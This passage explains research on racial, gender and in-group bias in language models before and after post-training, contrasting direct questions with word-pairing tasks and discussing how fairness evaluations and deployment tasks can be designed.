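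When asked directly before post-training, Llama 3 70B agreed with 49.6 per cent of statements linking "black" with bad traits, guilt or weapons. Afterwards, it agreed with 8.1 per cent. When the task was to pair words, however, the share of answers that linked "black" with these things rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent after post-training.

Tests on a smaller version of the model suggested a possible explanation. After post-training, it tended to process "black" and "white" in the pairing task as colours, so it may not have applied whatever it had learned about racial prejudice. Steering it to treat the words as races lowered the share of biased responses from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent.

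However, when the researchers in the same study replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the larger model's biased share after post-training was 38.5 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Some of the 91.4 per cent may therefore reflect the colour black's gloomy associations rather than beliefs about Black people.

Others judge a system by what it does in use, so they consider a model fair if it treats people fairly, whatever associations remain inside it. Post-training does change behaviour. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested 77 models in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They found that nearly all the base models, but only some of the post-trained ones, clearly favoured the speaker's own group when completing sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Bai and colleagues also point out that a model with no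 stereotyped associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

To show that hidden prejudice matters, critics need evidence that it changes what happens to people in a realistic task, such as which of two equally good nurses gets an interview. A high score on a word test is not enough. Critics could also show that the prejudice returns under ordinary conditions, such as when users write in another language or a company trains the model further for its own use.

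Anyone judging how a system behaves in use needs tests that resemble that use, including indirect cues, comparisons between people, and cases that call for no correction. Good results on direct questions are not enough. Using such questions, *TriEval* (2026) found no bias in four models, but it warns that post-training would be expected to produce this result and that it does not prove the models are fair.

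A company can also change the task. Marcuzzi and colleagues advise assessing people one at a time where possible, so a hospital could score each application separately instead of asking a model to choose between two. That may reduce bias but won't always remove it. One model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, showed a strong bias against men when asked who was likely to have written an abusive sentence, even when the researchers asked about each gender separately.
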